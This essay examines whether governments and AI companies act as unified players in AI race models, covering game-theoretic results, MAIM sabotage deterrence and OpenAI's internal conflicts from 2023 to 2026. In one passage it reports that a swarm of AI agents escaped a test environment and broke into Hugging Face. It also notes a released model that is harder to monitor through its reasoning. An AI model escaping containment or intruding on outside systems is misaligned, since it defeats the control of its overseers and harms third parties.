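
Most formal models of an AI race give each competitor one set of preferences and one decision to make. This is a sensible start, because nobody could solve a model that included every ministry and company. But some results change a great deal if a faction with its own stake in the outcome decides for one side, and this can make disaster more or less likely.

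### A race between united teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

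Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is above 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, safety and the risk of disaster are both one half. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

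The race is more dangerous if both teams can see each other's capabilities. The team behind will then cut its safety to overtake unless the extra danger outweighs the gain, which limits the leader's safety to its lead divided by the enmity, e. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the average lead is a third, so the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

Applying this model to real countries requires deciding what counts as a team. If the US and China are one team each, the risk in the first example is 50 per cent. But if the real competitors are four American companies and one Chinese company, and the American companies hate losing to one another as much as to the Chinese company, there are five teams and the risk is 80 per cent. Treating a country as one team could therefore greatly understate the danger. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer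 if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best team is rarely weak when there are many.

We also have to decide whose enmity to use. A company's founder may hate losing to a rival, while its engineers have friends there and care half as much about losing. In a race between two such companies, the formula gives a 50 per cent risk if the founders set the level of safety and no risk if the engineers do.

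### A game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster

Grace describes a simpler game, in which each side either builds advanced AI or passes. A side that builds loses 1. If it builds alone, it also takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. A side that builds alone therefore loses 1 and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1, and the side that passed loses 10 either way. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each loses 1 from building and an average of 5 from the risk of disaster, for a total of −6. If both pass, each gets 0.

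Each side does best by matching the other, so both passing and both building are equilibria (outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice). Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If q is the chance that the other side will build, building is worth −1 − 5q and passing is worth −10q, so building is better whenever q is above 20 per cent. A government that would prefer restraint therefore has to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will pass before it passes too. News that a reckless faction might take over the rival government could start the race.

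The best choice also depends on the chance of disaster. If Grace's other numbers stay the same, a side should always build when that chance is below 45 per cent, never build when it is above 90 per cent, and match its rival when it is in between.

Grace treats each side as having a single will. The table below adds two cases to her model in which side A is divided. Both keep her payoffs for the countries and change only what building is worth to the people who decide for side A.

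| Who decides for side A | Pass, B passes | Build, B passes | Pass, B builds | Build, B builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A united country | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Match B |
| A faction that privately gains 2 from building | 0 | 1 | −10 | −4 | Always build |
| A faction with a veto that loses an extra 5 from building | 0 | −6 | −10 | −11 | Always pass |

The faction that gains from building might be a company hoping for government contracts, or a minister whose department would grow. It builds regardless of what B does. B can see this and builds too, since −6 is better than −10. Each country ends up with −6, and even the faction gets −4 instead of the 0 it would have had if both sides had passed. The faction can't credibly promise to pass, because it would gain by building once B had passed. Any private gain above 1 produces this result.

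The faction with the veto might be a legislature whose voters live near the data centres and fear an accident. It blocks building whatever B does. B then gets 0 for passing and −1 for building alone, so it passes. Mutual restraint is now the only equilibrium, so division has made both countries safer than they could be sure of being if both were united. But this requires the faction's extra loss from building to be more than 4. If it were 3, building would be worth −9 to the faction when B builds, which is still better than −10 for passing, and A would go back to matching B. B also has to believe that the veto will hold. It will build if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that A's president will get round the legislature.

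Suppose both countries are divided, and A has the faction with the veto while B has the one with the private gain. B builds and A doesn't, so A's people lose 10, more than they would have lost in an open race. We therefore can't tell whether to be more or less worried just from learning that a rival is divided. We also need to know who can start or stop the project, and what those people stand to gain or lose themselves.

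Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side splits its effort between safety and speed. In one version, misaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the other side puts everything into speed, and a side that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first. Working only on safety is still the better choice, partly because the model assumes that half of that work also protects the other side. The real share depends on the rival's internal workings. If the rival's managers distrust foreign research, or its safety staff have no say over the product, much less of the work will be used.

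### Why don't rivals make a deal?

In both Grace's game and real conflicts, the two sides would often be better off with an agreement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible states sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. War is worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a share c of the prize and B a share d, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c and p + d.

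Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states with such a range of deals might still fight. The first is that each knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. If both sides are sure of winning, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. The second is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal, for example because it will be stronger in ten years and everyone expects it to demand more then.

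Talks about slowing AI can break down even between two perfectly united governments. Either may hide how good its models are, or be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit a lead. So a breakdown alone does not show that factions were to blame.

Domestic politics plays a small part in Fearon's argument. States might also fight because they can't divide what they want, such as a throne. Rival claimants could in principle take turns, and when such solutions are ruled out, Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the reason. He acknowledges in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. He leaves out wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he considers them very important in practice.

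### When the decision-maker gains more than the country

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, modeled the cases that Fearon left out. In each country, one pivotal person, such as a monarch or the median voter, decides whether to fight. This person's "political bias" is their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A ruler who owns a tenth of the country's wealth but would keep three-tenths of the plunder has a bias of 3, compared with 1 for a typical citizen.

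In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes four-tenths of the loser's. Each country therefore expects to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 that war destroys, plus half of 40), so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A biased leader multiplies the gain by the bias and attacks if the result is more than 30, which requires a bias above 1.5.

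War may still be avoidable if the countries can pay each other. A leader with a bias of 3 values the gains from war at 60 and expects a net gain of 30 from fighting. An unbiased neighbour expects to lose 10 in a war, so it would pay up to 10 to prevent one. The biased leader values a payment of 10 at 30, which is just enough to prevent the war. If the bias were 4, the leader would need a payment of 12.5, and the neighbour would refuse. If both leaders have a bias of 3, each expects to gain from war, so neither will pay and they fight.

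Two unbiased countries never fight in this model, provided they can make payments and the recipient can be held to the bargain. Jackson and Morelli suggest this as a reason why democracies rarely fight one another, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased, which the model doesn't test.

Something similar could happen with AI. An official who expects a well-paid job in the industry, or a company head who has influence with the president, might receive a far larger share of the profits from a race than an ordinary citizen while facing the same risk of dying in a disaster. If such a person decided policy, the country might race when most of its people would prefer a deal. A president who expects voters to punish any accident but give little credit for technical progress would have a bias below 1, and would be more cautious than the country's citizens.

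A biased leader can also benefit the citizens. In the example, a country with a leader whose bias is 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting, so its voters may choose a hawk on purpose. A leader who is more aggressive than the public has therefore not necessarily escaped the public's control. The strategy fails if the neighbour's voters do the same or if circumstances change. If winners could take six-tenths of the loser's wealth instead of four-tenths, the same leader would refuse a payment of 10 and go to war.

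### Bargaining at two tables

Jackson and Morelli replace the typical citizen with a biased one, but still give each country a single decision-maker. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treats the argument within each country as part of the negotiation. A leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and one with the ministries, parties and interest groups at home, and needs an agreement that both groups will accept.

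Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy with more spending, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the US to stop holding down domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other governments were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a policy he privately favoured. American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press the US harder on oil imports. Putnam concludes that the minorities would probably have lost without foreign pressure, which would itself have failed without their support. If he is right, divisions inside the three governments made the agreement possible. A negotiator who treated each government's opening position as the will of the whole state could easily have given up too soon.

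A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic actors would accept. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 has yet to produce a shared text, so the example here is invented. Two countries are negotiating how many months of outside testing a company must complete before it releases its most capable model. In country A, the legislature, ministries and companies would accept up to six months. Their counterparts in country B, which is behind, insist on at least two. Both countries would accept any figure from two to six months.

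Now suppose A's legislature announces that it will reject anything over three months. A's negotiator can honestly tell B that four is impossible, and B may settle for three. A's small win-set has then secured it a better deal. But if the legislature won't accept more than one month, there is no deal, even if both presidents want a deal.

Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". During the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. Foreign observers may usually overestimate a rival's unity, but during negotiations they may be misled into underestimating it.

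A divided state may fail to keep a deal even after signing it. Suppose A's president agrees to three months and means it. The legislature then cuts the testing agency's budget, a ministry starts to grant waivers, and companies release models after one month. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. American negotiators once promised in trade talks to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato similarly failed to keep a promise to President Nixon about textiles.

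B can't easily tell a president who can't deliver from one who never meant to, and a cheat will claim to have been overruled. The two call for different remedies. The threat of a penalty may deter a president who is tempted to cheat, but it does little about one who lacks the votes, unless it helps to change some of them. B would do better to require A's legislature to pass the testing law before the agreement takes effect. At Bonn, the other governments worried a good deal about whether Jimmy Carter could deliver on oil prices, and hardly at all about whether he would cheat. He did deliver, though the last price controls didn't end until 1981.

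Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic approval that a deal needs, with or without a vote. The Japanese armed forces, for example, had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, ministries or the army could play a similar role in an AI agreement by refusing to carry it out.

Some evidence suggests that looking inside governments improves forecasts. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who began by making the usual assumption that each state acts as a single agent. They found that top decision-makers disagreed in half of the crises, and that understanding the internal bargaining significantly improved predictions, especially of the least that each side would accept. But they studied past crises, where an analyst already knows which disagreements mattered.

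### Can a threat of sabotage stop a divided rival?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers can deter each other from building superintelligence without a treaty. No great power, they say, will let a rival build it, because the rival's AI would be a danger whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. A threatened power would sabotage the project first, and a rival that expects this has reason to hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the superpowers. The possible attacks escalate from spying and secret tampering with training runs, to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

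The authors say that MAIM requires "rational actors", and they want to keep AI chips away from rogue regimes and "extremist factions". But responsible governments have factions too. For a threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to stop, the rival needs to supply four things:

1. Detection. Its leaders know what their own developers are doing, and notice when someone attacks a project.
2. Shared interpretation. Its engineers, spies and ministers draw the same conclusion from the attack.
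3. Authority to stop. Some person or office can order the developer to halt.
4. Obedience. The developer, and any agency that is helping it, carries out the order.

Published arguments about detection have mostly concerned the country making the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that foreign spies would struggle to see when a project had crossed a red line, because progress towards AI that does its own research is gradual and even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections.

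Sabotage can warn a rival only if the rival detects it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps an attacker hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, but they also say that early attacks can serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line. An attack that passes for an ordinary failure can't easily serve as a warning too. If the rival's engineers think they have a batch of faulty chips, the warning doesn't reach their president.

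Critics have also complained that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some ambiguity is useful. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Real governments have apparently respected this vague threat, which counts against the idea that only a perfectly unified government could do so. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that any of them had wanted to launch such an attack, for example on the American power grid.

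A divided rival is also easy to misread. If a state protects its projects against sabotage and ignores demands for openness, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample confirmation of "belligerent intentions". Yet a company might strengthen its data centres to keep out thieves, while the state's foreign ministry ignores the demands for some unrelated reason. Seeing one plan behind both would be the mistake that Jervis described, and it could lead an attacker to escalate.

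It is harder to judge whether a government has the authority to stop AI development. MIRI notes that private firms do most of the work on advanced AI, and that a government may let them continue because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race. The US government did take Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, so it can find the authority to act when the president wants to. But withdrawing a finished product is easier to check than ending secret research, and the government had no foreign attacker to defy.

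Whether subordinates obey their leaders matters on both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that states will be ready to act, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare attacks. Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments have so much foresight. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the agencies' eagerness is also a risk, because a cyber unit with standing permission to prepare attacks might launch one before its leaders had decided to, much as the Soviet generals in Cuba did when they fired on the U-2.

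Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation should reduce them. This seems right about accidents and misreadings, which governments could reduce by talking in advance. But the reply doesn't explain how a leader could be deterred from continuing a project they don't control.

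The four requirements would matter much less if sabotage could destroy a project outright, because the attacker would then need nothing from the rival, not even a working government. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do this. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, players for the US and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress without ending it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that delay is still useful, since a rival that has to defend its projects has fewer resources left for research.

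But if sabotage only delays a project, somebody in the rival country still has to decide to give it up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, see little reason why anyone would, because stopping is about as bad as being sabotaged. Stopping may be even worse for a political leader, who will be blamed at home for giving up the project but could blame foreigners if it failed under attack.

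MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than a training method, and a government would almost certainly know if it had one. But everybody would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

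## Do AI companies act with one will?

AI companies make many promises to develop their models carefully. These promises are a good guide to what a company will do only if the people who made them can bind everyone else at the company, including their own successors. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether firms work this way. A lawsuit has recently produced a lot of evidence about how OpenAI nearly collapsed in 2023.

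### What is a firm?

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who agree on vague aims but keep disagreeing about specific ones. The coalition holds together because nobody has to settle all the disagreements at once. Each department deals with its own part of a problem, and managers accept the first plan they find that does well enough on every aim. They also attend to conflicting aims at different times, so a factory may run long, cheap batches in spring and rush out special orders in summer. In good years the firm has "slack", more money and staff than it needs, which managers can use to give every group something.

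On this account, a firm can keep its promises most easily when resources are plentiful, but AI companies are usually short of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, called Superalignment, that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team, as Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* recounts. The promise may well have been sincere, but other teams also wanted the computing power.

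*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) starts with the conflict between owners and managers. A manager who owns a whole firm and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar. If she sells a fifth of the shares, the same dollar costs her only 80 cents, so she will spend more freely. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares or insist on auditors. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the resulting losses and the cost of supervision.

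Jensen and Meckling thought that every contract raises some version of the agency problem, and that a firm is little more than its contracts. In a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The essence of the firm*, they call the firm a "legal fiction" at the centre of "a multitude of complex relationships". They also warned against asking what a firm wants. People often think of a company as a person with intentions, a mistake nobody makes about the wheat market, though the behaviour of both results from many separate bargains.

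Gindis (2009) criticises economists who treat the firm as a fiction or reduce it to its parts. The criticism seems fair as far as the law is concerned. An engineer at OpenAI has a contract with OpenAI rather than with each of the other engineers, and that contract stays in force if the manager who signed it leaves. But a party to a contract needn't want anything, so Jensen and Meckling could still be right that it is a mistake to look for a company's motives. List and Pettit would say that whether it is a mistake depends on whether the company notices and corrects its own contradictions.

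### How a bonus can reduce safety testing

A company can also drift from its promises even when nobody inside opposes them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. They used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and their workers would respond to incentives. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

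Suppose a team at an AI company has 100 working days before a release, which it divides between building features and testing safety. The team gets satisfaction worth $1,000 from its first day on either task, and $10 less from each further day on that task. On a fixed salary, it spends 50 days on each. The AI model has ten serious flaws and the team finds one for every ten days of testing, so five flaws reach the public.

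The company can count finished features, but can't easily tell a careful safety test from a perfunctory one. To speed up the release, it offers a $400 bonus for each day's worth of features. The team now moves days from testing to features until another day on either is worth the same to it. This happens at 70 days on features and 30 on testing, when another day of features brings $300 of satisfaction plus the $400 bonus, and another day of testing brings $700 of satisfaction.

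Now suppose the chief executive gives a heartfelt speech about safety that raises the value the team puts on each day of testing by $200.

| What the company does | Days on features | Days on testing | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Bonus for features | 70 | 30 | 7 |
| Bonus and speech | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| Speech alone | 40 | 60 | 4 |

The team that gets both the speech and the bonus tests for ten days fewer than the team on a fixed salary, though nobody in this company chose less safety. The manager who set the bonus wanted more features, the team cares about testing as much as it ever did, and the safety policy hasn't changed. The chief executive's speech adds ten days of testing with or without the bonus. But an outsider who heard the speech and rightly judged it sincere would still be wrong to expect more testing than before.

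Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of output exists. Another remedy is to split the job, so that people who do measurable work get bonuses and people who do the rest get a salary. AI companies do something like this when they set up separate safety teams, although those teams then need the authority to delay a release. How well the example fits a real company depends on how the company pays and promotes people, which outsiders seldom know in detail. The example also leaves out the owners' fear of a scandal, which might persuade them to set a smaller bonus.

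### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023?

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer that June that it was important that the board could fire him. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

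On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, later sued the company, Altman and Microsoft for betraying its nonprofit mission. Most of the main participants gave sworn evidence in the trial in spring 2026.

| Actor | Source of power | What they did |
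|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Legal right to dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, then agreed to his return |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and director | A vote on the board and knowledge of the company | Wrote a memo against Altman, voted to dismiss him, then backed his return |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Evidence about Altman; two days as interim chief executive | Helped the board to make its case, then talked to Altman about coming back |
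| Sam Altman | Loyalty of staff and investors; influence over what the board heard | Negotiated his return |
| Staff | Ability to leave together | More than 750 threatened to resign |
| Microsoft | Money, computing power and jobs | Offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him |

The directors had the legal authority but knew little about the company. Helen Toner, another director, testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. By her account, reported by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than any single event.

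According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors because he believed that Altman, had he known about the discussions, would have found a way to make them disappear. Murati supplied some of the material for the memo. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She also said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether what he told her was true. This is one witness's account, given under oath but in response to lawyers for Musk who were looking for damaging testimony. If she is right, an internal rule about safety reviews depended on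 whether a colleague checked what the chief executive had told her.

The directors' authority lasted only until the staff refused to accept their decision. Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three senior researchers resigned on the night of the dismissal. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that evaluated potential risks from AI, so the division was not simply between people who cared about safety and people who cared about money. But money also mattered, because many employees owned shares and expected to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

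Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that OpenAI's board's handling of Altman's firing was "amateur city" and that he could not get clear answers from the directors. According to Courthouse News, he worried that employees would leave in large numbers, and wanted to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, before they could start a company or join a rival. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable because they had somewhere else to work. The threat would also have been weaker if OpenAI had needed fewer people, as may happen at companies where AI does more of the work.

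Some participants were on both sides. Fortune (2026) reported that during the crisis Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes evidence that she was discussing Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision to remove him. Sutskever, who had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, said publicly three days after the dismissal that he regretted his part in it. The directors meanwhile considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Sutskever's deposition as reported in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

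On Peter French's view of companies, OpenAI dismissed Altman, because the body with authority to decide did so by its own rules. Altman's remark in June was accurate in the same sense, but anyone who relied on it to predict who would be running OpenAI at the end of November would have been wrong. An analyst with a cruder model of OpenAI, as a business trying to protect its value, would not have foreseen the dismissal but would probably have guessed that it wouldn't last.

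The board may have had some real power, but the directors gave the staff almost no reasons for their decision, and the evidence they had collected remained private for years. If they had shown the memo to senior employees on the first day, some might have supported the decision.

### What did the staff letter show?

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, had too much support from management to be a staff revolt. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI published its own statement in favour. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The 394 signatories at OpenAI were therefore supporting something close to the company's official position.

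The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories didn't all want the same thing either. They could agree to request tools to slow AI development because the request didn't specify when anybody should use them. OpenAI's statement places the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company could endorse all this and keep developing AI at full speed without breaking its word, so the letter is better evidence of what people in the industry believe than of what their employers will do.

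Nearly a quarter of the people who signed the letter on the first day (267 of 1,134) did so anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list that a user called akrolsmir posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a little odd, given that some of the industry's most senior people had signed. Some may have feared for their jobs, while others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

We can learn more about divisions within AI companies from a letter that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed earlier in 2026. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take on work that Anthropic had lost by refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The employees were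 therefore asking their own managers to give up possible business.

A company can contradict its own statements without being divided. Researchers can partly supervise an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that he wants to prevent a race towards designs that make this impossible. Yet OpenAI released Astra, a model it had acknowledged would be harder to monitor, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company to explain why. Researchers like Pachocki may have lost an argument with the people who sell products. Or everyone at OpenAI may want the whole industry to accept a limit, while nobody there wants OpenAI to accept it alone. A united company could hold this second view, and its statements about what "we" should avoid would still be a poor guide to its next release.

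### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Within three weeks OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

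Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said a manager told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They add that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

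OpenAI gave a very different explanation. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

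The two sides disagree more about motives than about events. Wang accepts that she opened the email. Korbak and Balesni accept that they dealt closely with outsiders but say their jobs required it. Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was going on, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If so, one part of the company may have encouraged what another part punished, much as Anthropic says one part of the US government approved a model that another part blocked. Alternatively, the three may have broken rules that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to see the policies in force at the time and know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke them.

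The researchers worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict METR's access, which would break Altman's promise. But OpenAI could also keep the promise and make the access less useful. Evaluators who can enter the building and read the documents still rely on employees to tell them which documents matter, and employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may say less. A forecaster should therefore ask both whether the evaluators got in and whether the staff felt free to talk to them.

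### What can we learn from resignations?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

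Robinson's resignation is better evidence about OpenAI's commitments than Coxon's complaint. Outsiders use a company's safety reports to judge whether it follows its own rules, and the person in charge of writing OpenAI's reports had lost confidence in the company. Coxon mainly complained that the companies had chosen the wrong course, which could be true even of a company whose departments all agree. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and stayed. Some employees who think the danger is serious leave and others stay, so the number of resignations is not a reliable measure of how many are worried.

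Resignations also give a one-sided picture. People who leave in protest have usually lost an argument, and the colleagues who won it seldom give their side in public. In one week of February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) notes that their exact reasons varied. Reorganisations can also be hard to interpret, partly because it can be unclear what counts as a team. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and told TNW that the leaders responsible for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

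If Cyert and March are right that a company is a coalition, each departure also changes what the company will do next. When safety researchers leave, those who remain disagree less, so it is more accurate to describe the company as having a single will. But its aims may now be further from the promises it made while the researchers were there. OpenAI was probably easier to model as one actor in 2026 than in November 2023, because several people who had opposed Altman had left.

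### What makes a company act consistently?

Some companies have a founder whom nobody can outvote. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but controls about 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. He spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from many investors, who could not stop him. It makes sense to study Zuckerberg to predict Meta's strategy. OpenAI's Sam Altman had no such shares in 2023, so a few directors could remove him. Elon Musk seems to have understood the value of control early. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children. Musk disputes Altman's account of his motives.

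A company controlled by its founder will act consistently with the founder's wishes, but it may still break its promises. If Zuckerberg changes his mind, Meta's board cannot hold the company to what he said last year.

A company's leaders can use its hierarchy to impose their will even without special shares. A minister who stalls a president's order may have allies in the legislature and a department that depends on him, but a manager can dismiss an employee in an afternoon. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they show that OpenAI's leaders could act quickly against staff who, by their own account, had support from some senior people. This power weakens when many employees resist at once, as they did in 2023.

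Companies also give employees shares so that everyone gains when the company does well. This has little effect on ordinary work, including the daily choice between features and tests. An engineer who owns 0.01 per cent of a company and adds $100,000 to its value by working late gains $10. Shares matter much more when a single decision could determine whether the company succeeds or fails. If the company is worth $86 billion, the engineer's stake is worth $8.6 million, which is a strong reason to oppose a board that seems about to destroy the company. Shared ownership can therefore unite a workforce on the largest questions, but it unites them around the share price rather than a mission such as OpenAI's.

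### Why sue the company?

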